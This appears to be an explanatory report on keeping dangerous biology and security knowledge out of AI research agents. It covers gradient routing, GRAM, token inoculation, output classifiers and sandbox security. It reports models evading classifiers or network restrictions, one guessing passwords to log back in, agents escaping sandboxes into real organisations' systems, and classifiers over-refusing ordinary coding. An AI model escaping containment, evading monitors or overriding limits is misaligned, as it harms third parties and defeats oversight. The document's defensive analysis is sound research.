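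Cloud and colleagues call the effect behind this result *absorption*. Once the new neurons have learned something about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those. In a separate experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the network, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position.

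They also tried the method on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the whole model; its prediction error rose slightly more on general web text than on virology papers. The researchers then trained it for 32 steps on web text to repair it, and on virology texts to see whether the knowledge would return. The error on virology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 on web text. So the model had lost some virology knowledge, but the test used only two virology texts.

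### SGTM: dedicated weights and unlabelled text

SGTM, or selective gradient masking, is an improved version from December 2025. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject. In their main experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads, the parts of a network that draw on earlier words, and 64 of 4,096 neurons. They then sorted the training text into three groups and treated each group differently:

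- On text labelled as dangerous, all the weights make the prediction, but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text that is confidently harmless, the training procedure switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network has to predict and learn alone.
- On everything else, all the weights predict and all of them learn.

During training, the developer turns the reserved weights off for some harmless text, which prepares the network for their deletion. The earlier method did not prepare the network this way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

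SGTM can do better than a filter on unlabelled text. In a test on stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish but left 20% of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. The leak shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

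The researchers converted each Wikipedia model's prediction error into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same quality with 95% less computation. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Filter on biology only | 95% | 7% | −10% |
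| Filter on biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary model on general knowledge because they were trained on more general text in place of the removed material. The related subjects are of little use to an alignment research agent. On these numbers alone, the broad filter gives the better restricted model, because it removes nearly as much biology as SGTM and improves general knowledge. SGTM's advantage is that one training run can also give the developer a version that keeps the knowledge.

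That fuller version needs careful tuning. With the settings in the table, so few weights were allowed to learn biology that the model was poor at it even before Shilov and colleagues deleted anything, with a penalty of 85%. When they reserved more neurons and let some shared weights learn from biology too, the penalty fell to 30% before deletion and was 88% after. These settings give the developer a full model that knows more biology, but the restricted model also retains more of it.

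### GRAM: one module per subject

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) gives each dangerous subject its own compartment, so a developer can remove virology and keep cybersecurity, or the reverse. Roland and colleagues added a small group of neurons for each subject to every layer of a standard network. The original network, which they call the core, is used for every prediction.

During training on general text, the core predicts and learns. Some of the time, the training procedure also switches on one random module and trains it, so that the core works equally well with or without a module. On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together, and the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns, but the core learns only some of the time. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a given user shouldn't have.

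How often the core learns from dangerous text is adjustable, with the same tradeoff as in SGTM. On children's stories, Roland and colleagues measured performance on a scale where 1 means as good as an ordinary model. When the core never learned from the special topics, the model scored 0.69 on topics whose modules they had deleted and 0.88 on topics whose modules they had kept. When the core always learned from them, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. In their main experiment, the core learned from half of the dangerous batches, so the core that remained after deletion had been trained directly on some text from every subject.

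The scale is called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = training steps in which an ordinary model reaches this error / steps in its whole run

Suppose an ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and a GRAM model without its virology module has the same final virology error that the ordinary model had at step 10,000. The ratio is then 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5. Models improve more slowly as training goes on, so a model at 0.5 may predict virology only a little worse than a model at 1.

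### Results against filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, MaxEnt and two kinds of branching. In branching, the developer trains a base model on general text alone, then teaches it a withheld subject. One kind makes a complete copy of the model for each subject. The other uses LoRA, which freezes the base model and trains a small add-on for each subject. The table gives average compute ratios for models of about 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories with four removable topics.

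| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Complete copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matches filtering in every column. MaxEnt seems to work until retraining brings the removed topics back almost to the ordinary model's level. The two branching methods forget more but do worse on general stories, partly because the base model and the branches had to share a fixed training budget.

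The main experiment used real text and models with 800 million parameters. The core learned from about 16 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages, along with code and scientific papers. Four subjects each added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised software. GRAM and LoRA again came close to matching filtering on general text, the subjects they kept and the subjects they removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions, while GRAM and LoRA each used as much computation as one run.

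GRAM's four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, whereas switching on all four LoRA add-ons made the model worse at everything. GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a test on a 400-million-parameter model with half of the labels hidden, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

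A match with filtering means less here than it first seems to, because Roland and colleagues labeled data by source. Their filter dropped the virology papers but kept the web pages, which came from the same kind of educational web text in which Rathi and Radford found medical words in most documents. The difference shows in the scores. A GRAM run at 200 million parameters had a compute ratio of 0.69 on removed subjects. The compute ratio is roughly the reciprocal of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, so their 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 0.0001 and their 30-fold slowdown from document filtering to about 0.03.

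The two experiments differ in model size, subjects and test texts, and the GRAM average includes Lisp, which a model can partly predict from other programming languages. Even so, a GRAM model without its virology module probably still knows a lot of ordinary biology. To remove knowledge more thoroughly, a laboratory would also have to label the biology in its web pages, which would send far more than 0.25% of the corpus to the modules. Nobody has tested GRAM with modules that large.

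The retraining test was mild as well. The attacker had 512 sequences per subject, about half a million tokens, compared with the 92 million that the heavily filtered Wikipedia model needed to catch up. Roland and colleagues say this represents a limited adversary and that more data would partly restore even a filtered model.

### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and the larger the model, the further its performance on the removed subjects fell behind that of an ordinary model of the same size. They attribute this to small models mostly learning the general structure of language, which any text can teach, while larger models learn more facts that only specialist text contains. The evidence is weaker for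 the two largest sizes, which had only one run each.

Larger models also resisted retraining better, but this is partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker's data stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold, which made the attack relatively weaker.

The compute ratio compares a model with an unrestricted model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms, since they learn more from everything else. This weakens the claim that removal improves with scale, because what matters to someone trying to build a weapon is how much help the model gives. A large model that is far behind its unrestricted counterpart may still give more help than a small model trained on everything.

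In all the module experiments, the researchers measured only how well models predict text. They did not test whether a model without its virology module could answer a practical question. They have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and post-training could strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

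### A restricted and a fuller model for alignment research

Since few alignment research tasks need weapons knowledge, a laboratory using GRAM could give most of its agents a version of the model with every module deleted. An agent that writes harmless laboratory questions for a jailbreak defence could have only the virology module, and one that builds secure test environments could have only the cybersecurity module. Each agent would then have only the dangerous knowledge its task requires, which is difficult to arrange with just one restricted model and one full one.

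Deleting a module from an agent's copy of the model is safer than switching the module off. Roland and colleagues showed that turning a module's strength up from zero to one restores the capability to its ordinary level without affecting the rest of the model. If the module remains in the file, anyone who steals the file gets the module too, and an agent that gained control of the software running it could switch the module back on. The laboratory could store the modules separately and load one only for an approved task. It would then have to run several versions of the model and would lose part of the saving that makes GRAM attractive.

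Kyle O'Brien suggests pretraining one model on filtered data and teaching the removed material only to a second version, which is the same idea as the branching methods in the table. Its advantage for alignment research is that the restricted version comes first. The base model has never trained on the text that the filter caught, whereas GRAM's core learns from some of it by design. Branching also avoids a new and complicated training procedure. However, the base model trains normally on any text that the filter misses, while GRAM's modules absorb some of that text.

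More thorough filtering probably makes the fuller branch more expensive to build. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model was much harder to retrain than their document-filtered one. That difficulty would hinder a thief, but the developer also faces it when building the fuller branch. The developer already has the missing text, though, and only has to pay for the computation.

That computation could be considerable. A model that trains on one subject for a while tends to forget others, so developers mix in general text. For the complete copies at 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues used four batches of general text for every batch of specialist text. The *Deep Ignorance* word list flagged about 8% of documents. If those documents contain about 8% of the text, teaching it back at the same ratio would take about 5 × 8% = 40% as much training as the original run. LoRA add-ons, which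 used equal amounts of general and specialist text, would reduce this to about 16%, though small add-ons may not be able to hold so much biology. Some of the general text could be new to the base model, so the computation spent on it wouldn't be wasted.

Unlearning is the option a laboratory could use immediately on a model it already has. It protects poorly against theft, and RMU reacts to sensitive keywords, which makes it awkward for agents that read jailbreak tests. It might still work as an extra layer on a filtered or modular model. RMU scrambles the model's processing of any text on the unlearned subject, so it may stop an agent from using a virology paper that it finds, as circuit breaking did in O'Brien's experiments. Filtering alone doesn't do this. In an experiment on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues found that gradient routing combined with RMU withstood retraining better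 than either method alone.

Two versions from the same run will also share most of their weights, and probably their goals. If the restricted agent is misaligned, the fuller one is likely to be misaligned in the same way, and it has the knowledge to do more damage. If the fuller version is given only a few tasks, people can review each of its sessions. But nearly all the laboratory's evidence about the model's behaviour then comes from the restricted version, so it has little experience of the fuller one, which it most needs to understand.

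## Offensive security and its overlap with programming

An alignment research agent can do nearly all of its documented work without biology, but it constantly writes and debugs code. Much of computer security also consists of reading code closely and working out how it fails, so removing security knowledge is more likely than removing virology to make the agent worse at everything else. How much worse depends on which security ability the laboratory removes. Some are hard to distinguish from good programming, while others rely on material that an alignment researcher rarely sees.

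### Five security abilities

Anthropic sorts security work into four classes to decide what its classifiers should block on Claude Fable 5. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that professional testers do with permission and criminals do without it. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence, and benign use includes debugging and running cloud servers.

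The table lists these classes alongside five security abilities. Nobody has measured how much each ability overlaps with the programming that alignment research needs, so the third column is a judgement based on what the work involves.

| Ability | What it involves | Overlap with everyday research programming | Anthropic's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing secure code | Building software that handles hostile input and permissions safely | Nearly complete | Benign |
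| Finding flaws in source code | Reading code to see where it could misbehave | Large | Low-risk, or high-risk if other available models would miss the flaw |
| Finding flaws in compiled programs | Doing the same without the readable code | Small | No class of its own, though Claude Opus 5's classifiers block it |
| Exploit development | Turning a flaw into a working attack | Small | High-risk |
| Intrusion across networks | Moving from one machine to others towards a goal | Moderate | High-risk |

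Writing secure code is ordinary programming with some thought for who might misuse the result. A scoring server needs that thought, though a one-off training script hardly does. In the weak-to-strong project, for example, the agents tricked the scoring server.

Finding security flaws in source code is similar to debugging. When a training run gives an implausible result, a researcher reads the code to find the mistake. A security specialist reads code in the same way, then asks whether somebody could trigger the mistake on purpose. It is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's ability to find security flaws without damaging its ability to debug.

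A compiler translates readable code into machine instructions. Most machine-learning researchers never use the knowledge of processors needed to study those instructions, because they work with readable and mostly open code. Engineers who speed up programs for graphics processors are an exception. Anthropic regards searching compiled programs for flaws as mainly an attacker's method, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

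Exploit development takes detailed knowledge of particular software and its built-in protections. It also takes persistence through many failed attempts, which anyone good at debugging has. The detailed knowledge has little use in training a model to be honest. Its main use in alignment research is in studying whether an agent could break out of its test environment.

Intrusion requires knowledge of systems administration, such as how accounts and network services work, and the ability to plan over many steps. Agents that run experiments on a cluster of machines need some of the same knowledge, and planning is the ability laboratories most want in an automated researcher. A filter could therefore remove descriptions of past intrusions, but it would not make sense to remove the planning ability needed to organise one.

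### Anthropic's models without security training

Anthropic has held back security training from several of its models, which provides some evidence on whether a model can be good at programming without being equally good at offensive security. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in 2026, the company experimented with ways of selectively reducing security ability. It still reported that the model was clearly better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering. In Anthropic's later comparison of research-engineering tasks, Opus 4.7 made a difficult piece of low-level code run 372 times faster. The company equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human effort.

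Opus 4.7 remained a strong research engineer after Anthropic's experiment with its security abilities. There is no copy trained in the usual way to compare it with, so outsiders can't tell how much the experiment reduced those abilities or any others.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training the next two models in the series, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on security tasks. The Opus 5 system card gives test results for both models and for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and offers only to vetted partners. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests, so the scores reflect what the models could do without classifiers blocking them.

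| Test | Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench | Complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
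| CyScenarioBench | Simulated operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, an internal Anthropic test, the model has to find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints and then build on it. It covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. The Firefox test supplies 50 groups of known crashes in an older version of the browser, with its outer defences removed, and allows five attempts at each. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. CyScenarioBench, from the security firm Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks, and Anthropic ran nine of its challenges.

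The OSS-Fuzz results are the best evidence of how well the models find flaws. Opus 5 succeeded on nearly the same number of targets as Mythos 5 and on twice as many as Opus 4.8. Anthropic interprets the Firefox result the same way, but that test gives the model the crashes at the start, so a partial score there measures the first steps of exploitation more than the ability to find flaws.

The models differed much more in how often they turned a partial success into a working exploit. On Firefox, the rate was 98% for Mythos 5, 60% for Opus 5, and 13% for Opus 4.8. Across the three tests that count complete exploits, Opus 5 produced between about a third and three-quarters as many as Mythos 5.

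Results on intrusion are mixed. Mythos 5 was well ahead of Opus 5 on CyScenarioBench, but the UK's AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. Opus 5 completed a simulated office network in eight of ten attempts. On a second network with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model finished a third simulation, of an industrial control system. The institute cautions that its networks are small and have no defenders who respond to an attack.

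### Why Opus 5 lags at exploitation

Anthropic deliberately left security tasks out of Opus 5's training, but the scores don't establish that this omission caused the gap in exploitation between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the difference as a deliberate outcome. However, Anthropic has released no version of Opus 5 that was trained on security tasks, and the two models differ in other ways. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5 and may well be larger.

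There is some reason to think the cause is specific to exploitation, because Opus 5 nearly matches Fable 5 in ordinary programming, where a generally weaker model should also lag. Opus 5 scored 79.2% to Fable 5's 80% on SWE-bench Pro, which tests models on fixing problems in real software projects, and 53.4% to 53.5% on FrontierCode, a similar test with stricter grading. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three of six research-engineering tasks and trailed it on the other three.

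That pattern is consistent with the missing training, but it would also appear if Mythos 5 had received unusually heavy security training, or if greater model size helped exploitation more than programming. Fable 5's scores may also understate the underlying model's programming ability, because its classifiers can hand some requests to Opus 4.8.

Leaving out security training may not reliably limit a model's ability to exploit flaws. Neither of two successive Opus models had such training, yet between the first and the second, working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 attempts, and complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes this to general improvement. Leaving out the training may have delayed the ability to exploit flaws, but it didn't keep that ability low.

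The results also don't test the removal of knowledge. Anthropic left out practice, meaning tasks on which the model could have improved by trial and error. Opus 5 still learned from text on the public internet, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that the company removed writing about security. A model pretrained without such text might do much worse at exploitation, and it might also do worse at programming, but these scores don't show whether either would happen.

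Opus 5 does the engineering side of AI research about as well as Mythos 5 but is clearly worse at building attacks, so the two abilities need not improve together. A laboratory that skips security tasks when training an agent for alignment research loses no performance that Anthropic's published tests can detect, though the agent may still be good at finding flaws.

### Marking security knowledge in place

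*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) proposes keeping dangerous knowledge in the model and controlling when the model uses it. In their method, *token inoculation*, the researchers first train an existing model further on text from a dangerous subject, with a special marker in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune it on dangerous questions, teaching it to answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker for ordinary users, so the model refuses their dangerous questions.

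On biology, the method cut a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the dangerous questions of the WMDP test from 79.2% to 17.9%. The model's average on general biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training lowered the dangerous score to 1.9% but also lowered the average to 47.9%, because the model began refusing harmless questions.

The researchers had to change their method for security. In biology, encyclopaedia articles had been enough to preserve the model's other knowledge during the first stage. In security, they added 4,173 documents from within the field, nearly five for each of the 849 hazardous ones, and in the second stage they added almost 3,000 harmless security questions. They explain that harmless security knowledge is closer to the dangerous kind, and that a model would otherwise tend to refuse harmless questions.

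This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that their unlearning method worked worse with such closely related text. A model with token inoculation has no lost knowledge to relearn, and the extra text helps it learn which requests to refuse and which to answer.

Lee and colleagues' method for identifying hazardous security text also shows how close the subject is to programming. They built a scale running from conceptual or defensive writing to practical, low-level writing, and defined the practical end with a list of keywords. Alongside the names of hacking tools, the list contains "printf" and "malloc", two of the most common functions in C, and processor instructions such as "push", "call" and "test". The method compares the meaning of whole sentences with the scale, so a single keyword doesn't determine the result. A pretraining filter that used the same words directly would discard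 a great deal of harmless code.

Lee and colleagues report that models kept more of their security ability with token inoculation than with unlearning or refusal methods at the same level of dangerous knowledge. They measured remaining ability with multiple-choice tests of computer security, college computer science and non-scientific subjects. The tests did not include writing programs, so the results don't show how the methods affected coding ability.

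Their biology experiments also give a reason not to remove dangerous knowledge. They varied how many of the answers given with the marker were correct, and models that kept more of their dangerous knowledge tended to be better at telling questions they should refuse from ones they should answer (a moderate correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs). If the same holds in security, where harmless and harmful requests look alike, a model that knows little about attacks may refuse a lot of legitimate work.

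Whether that matters depends on the threat. Token inoculation relies on outsiders never getting the weights and on the company controlling the marker. When the researchers supplied the marker, the model's score on dangerous biology returned to 80.4%. A user who typed the marker into a question got slightly more refusals than before, but a thief with the weights could insert it properly. A misaligned agent is the harder case because the model still has the knowledge, and only a trained habit of refusing keeps the agent from using it.

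### Classifiers that interrupt the work

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public with strict classifiers and Mythos 5 to selected partners with fewer restrictions. On Opus 5, which has a similar system, a small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes suspicious requests to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Blocked requests usually go to an older model, Opus 4.8, which CyberScoop points out still has considerable dual-use security ability.

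Because the knowledge remains in the model, the protection is only as good as the classifier. In outside tests of Opus 5, the firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards and succeeded on one task, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and one other model, following a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws it should have declined to look for. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also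 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

How often this interrupts work depends heavily on the kind of work. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of user sessions involve no fallback to the older model, according to the news outlet Samaa TV. But in Anthropic's own run of FrontierBench, a set of 74 difficult command-line tasks that includes machine-learning performance work, the classifiers refused 42% of calls to Fable 5, affecting 26% of attempts. For Opus 5, they refused 5% of calls, affecting 4% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifier in the same set-up.

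Some of Fable 5's refusals were probably unrelated to hacking, because FrontierBench includes computational biology and Anthropic had also set Fable 5's biology classifier very broadly. The refusals also clustered, plausibly because an agent carries its earlier text forward, so a passage that triggers the classifier once can trigger it again at the next step. If 42% of calls fell within 26% of attempts, the affected attempts must have averaged at least twice as many calls as the others.

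Anthropic expects Opus 5's classifiers to interrupt about 85% less often than Fable 5's. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 had 88% fewer refused calls and 85% fewer affected attempts. The main rule change allows everyone to search source code for flaws. Searching compiled programs, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits are still prohibited. Even with the looser rules, Opus 5's classifiers caught nearly as large a share of harmful examples as Fable 5's. This suggests that many of the interruptions came from work where security overlaps with ordinary programming, and that a developer can relax the rules there without letting through much more of the worst material.

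Two outside comparisons suggest how much the interruptions lower programming scores. Mercor, which runs the APEX-SWE software-engineering benchmark, scored the re-released Fable 5 at 54.8%, roughly 10 points below its June score, and links the drop to the new classifier. Scores on office-style professional tasks barely changed. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0 the later Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. By these figures, strict blocking lowered scores on programming tasks by between 5 and 10 points, although a vendor's blog and a benchmark owner's single comparison are weak evidence for a precise number.

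A laboratory can loosen the classifiers on its own internal agents. University groups and small safety organisations that use the public models mostly can't, although Anthropic offers exemptions to approved security researchers. Their results are also harder to interpret when a fallback model writes some of the answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how independent evaluators of Fable 5 had to search separate logs to learn which answers Opus 4.8 had written.

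Another safeguard directly affects alignment research because it covers requests about developing frontier language models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that it first applied this safeguard without telling users, which the company called "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then made the fallback to another model visible. An experiment in which the model changes halfway through without notice may be worse than one that stops.

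Although a classifier can examine a whole conversation before it decides, Fable 5's mistook ordinary debugging for hacking often enough to lower benchmark scores. A filter that sorts billions of training documents, using less compute on each, is likely to make more of these mistakes, and they would be harder to correct.

### Leaving out hacking, or all programming

Apparently, no published experiment has filtered security text out of pretraining and then measured how well the model writes and debugs code. The closest work, on GRAM, withheld a small set of security papers and measured only how well the models predicted text. A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one without security writing, and compare them on software tasks, repairing failed training runs, and tests such as OSS-Fuzz. Until someone does this, k, the slowdown that removal causes in unrelated work, is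 unknown for security.

An agent that knew less about security would be easier to contain if it proved untrustworthy, because many of the containment measures proposed in AI control research are security measures, such as isolated machines and restricted networks. Most of the security text that Shay Ben Moshe's narrow filter would exclude is about exploit development and intrusion, which share the least with research programming. The agents in Anthropic's alignment projects would have done almost as well without it.

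A narrow filter would probably leave a model able to find flaws in source code. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at this without any practice, which suggests that the ability comes with understanding code. An agent with a narrow filter could therefore still notice a mistake in the software that contains it, but it might struggle to use it to escape. That would be a real gain, but the jump in exploitation ability between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 makes it uncertain how long the gain would last as models improve.

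A broad filter would do more damage. Manuals that teach secure programming usually explain a flaw and its repair on the same page, so a filter that removed the flaw would also remove the repair. It would also remove much writing about low-level programming, network administration and debugging tools. Suppose a broad filter slowed all programming by 10%, and that 1% of the work needed the missing knowledge and took five times as long without it. The work would then take 0.99 × 1.10 + 0.01 × 5, or about 1.14, times as long. Of the 14% delay, about 10 points would come from damage to unrelated work and 4 from the missing knowledge. These inputs are invented, but damage to unrelated work would cause most of the delay across a wide range of plausible values, and for security, unlike biology, there is no evidence that this damage is small.

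Alignment research agents need to program in order to run experiments, and the agents in all three of Anthropic's projects spent their time writing and running training code. Some people have suggested going further and filtering out programming altogether, so that a model that wanted to escape would lack the means. An agent trained this way could at most propose ideas, criticise papers or grade answers, and somebody else would have to run the experiments. If another model ran them, it would have the programming knowledge the laboratory had tried to keep from its agents, and access to the same machines. If people ran them, the laboratory would again face the shortage of human labour that made automation attractive. Coding is also one of the main things AI companies sell, so no company would build its flagship this way, and the research agent would need its own pretraining run.

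Even a complete filter on hacking text would not prevent some of the behaviour that worries laboratories. While Anthropic's staff were trying out Opus 5, monitoring found the model trying to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. In one case an unfinished version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its task and had no aim of its own. Guessing common passwords takes no specialist knowledge, so filtering out security text would not have prevented it.

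## Securing the systems on which models are trained

The agents in Anthropic's three projects needed little security knowledge, partly because people had already built the isolated machines and scoring servers the agents used. A laboratory that automates its research will also want models to do much of the work of keeping those systems secure. Most of this work is careful engineering, but testing whether a barrier holds and working out what an intruder did require knowledge of how attacks work.

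### What has to be protected, and from whom

A laboratory has to protect its models' weights, its training code and methods, its data, and its *sandboxes*, the isolated computing environments where models run code during training and testing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organisation RAND, covers only theft of the weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 attack routes in nine groups. A thief with the weights needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's structure to use the model without restrictions. Weights are also easier to guard than ideas, because they take up terabytes and most people who use a model never need to copy them.

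RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations, and defines a security level to match each class. Eight of the 38 attack routes are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes. The experts agreed that insiders are a serious danger, but disagreed about physical intrusion, espionage and attacks through suppliers. Twelve of the routes, including bribery and armed break-ins, depend on physical access or on people. Guards and staff vetting deal with those twelve, and neither defence depends on hacking knowledge in the laboratory's models.

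RAND has since published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which lists 44 routes by which a company could lose its research methods. Some of these methods fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. That would be awkward for automated alignment research, where agents benefit from reading one another's results. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility meant to withstand the most capable states, partly by using links that carry data in only one direction. That facility is for running trained models, and a research cluster, where agents constantly train and alter models, would be harder to close off. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't get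 companies to Security Level 5.

Alignment research needs protection from tampering as well as theft. Someone who altered the training data or a scoring server could make an unsafe model look safe, and RAND's 2024 study did not cover such tampering. Many of the models that Anthropic's agents trained were small open ones whose weights anyone can download, so the weights that most needed protection in that work were the agents' own.

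Laboratories now also have to guard against their own models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists models hacking their way out of the company's systems as a risk alongside the theft of weights.

### Two failures in July 2026

OpenAI's agents were taking tests of hacking ability when they escaped their sandboxes and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had blocked direct internet access from the sandboxes, but they could still reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. That service was connected to the internet and had flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI has since removed the service from its research sandboxes, cut back outbound connections, and stopped giving many separate experiments the same login.

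The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests ran in an environment belonging to the security firm Irregular. The prompt told the model that the machines had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so the models didn't have to break through any barrier to get online.

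Preventing these failures required different kinds of expertise. OpenAI needed people who would treat a trusted service as a possible way out and could find unknown flaws in it. Anthropic and Irregular needed someone to check whether the test machines could connect to the internet.

Both companies then had to delay other research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A security failure can therefore delay research that needs no security knowledge.

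### What each step requires

The table divides the work into six steps. The last column contains estimates based on the two companies' accounts and on what the work involves.

| Step | What defenders do | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Listing threats | Decide who might attack what, and by which route | An overview of attack methods, and a realistic view of what models can do |
| Reviewing configurations | Check that connections, accounts and permissions match the plan | General engineering |
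| Isolating experiments | Build sandboxes and limit what they can reach | Mostly engineering to build, offensive knowledge to test |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Search software for weaknesses and repair them | Offensive knowledge to judge a flaw, mostly programming to fix it |
| Watching logs | Notice forbidden or unusual activity | Little for clear violations, more for disguised attacks |
| Responding to incidents | Stop the activity, reconstruct it, rebuild the systems | Offensive knowledge to reconstruct, engineering to rebuild |

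A restricted model could use published work such as RAND's as a starting point for listing threats. But RAND warns that its list is incomplete and that even some senior specialists don't know certain tools exist. Both July failures also involved a threat missing from RAND's list, which concerns the theft of weights. Anthropic concedes that a test environment containing only fictional targets may look low-risk, but that capable agents in it are still a substantial threat. Recognising this takes an understanding of models at least as much as of hacking.

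Reviewing configurations is the step a restricted agent could do best. Before each run, it could try to reach an outside address and stop the experiment if it succeeded. Anthropic now asks its outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. A simple check done every time would have helped more here than deeper knowledge of attacks, since Irregular already had expertise. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

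Isolation is harder because defenders have to allow for flaws they haven't found. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. Experiments cannot change their own network limits. Much of this is standard engineering, but testing it requires someone who can attack it. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. A restricted model is a poor choice for this test because, if it fails to escape, the laboratory learns little about whether the sandbox would hold a model that knows more.

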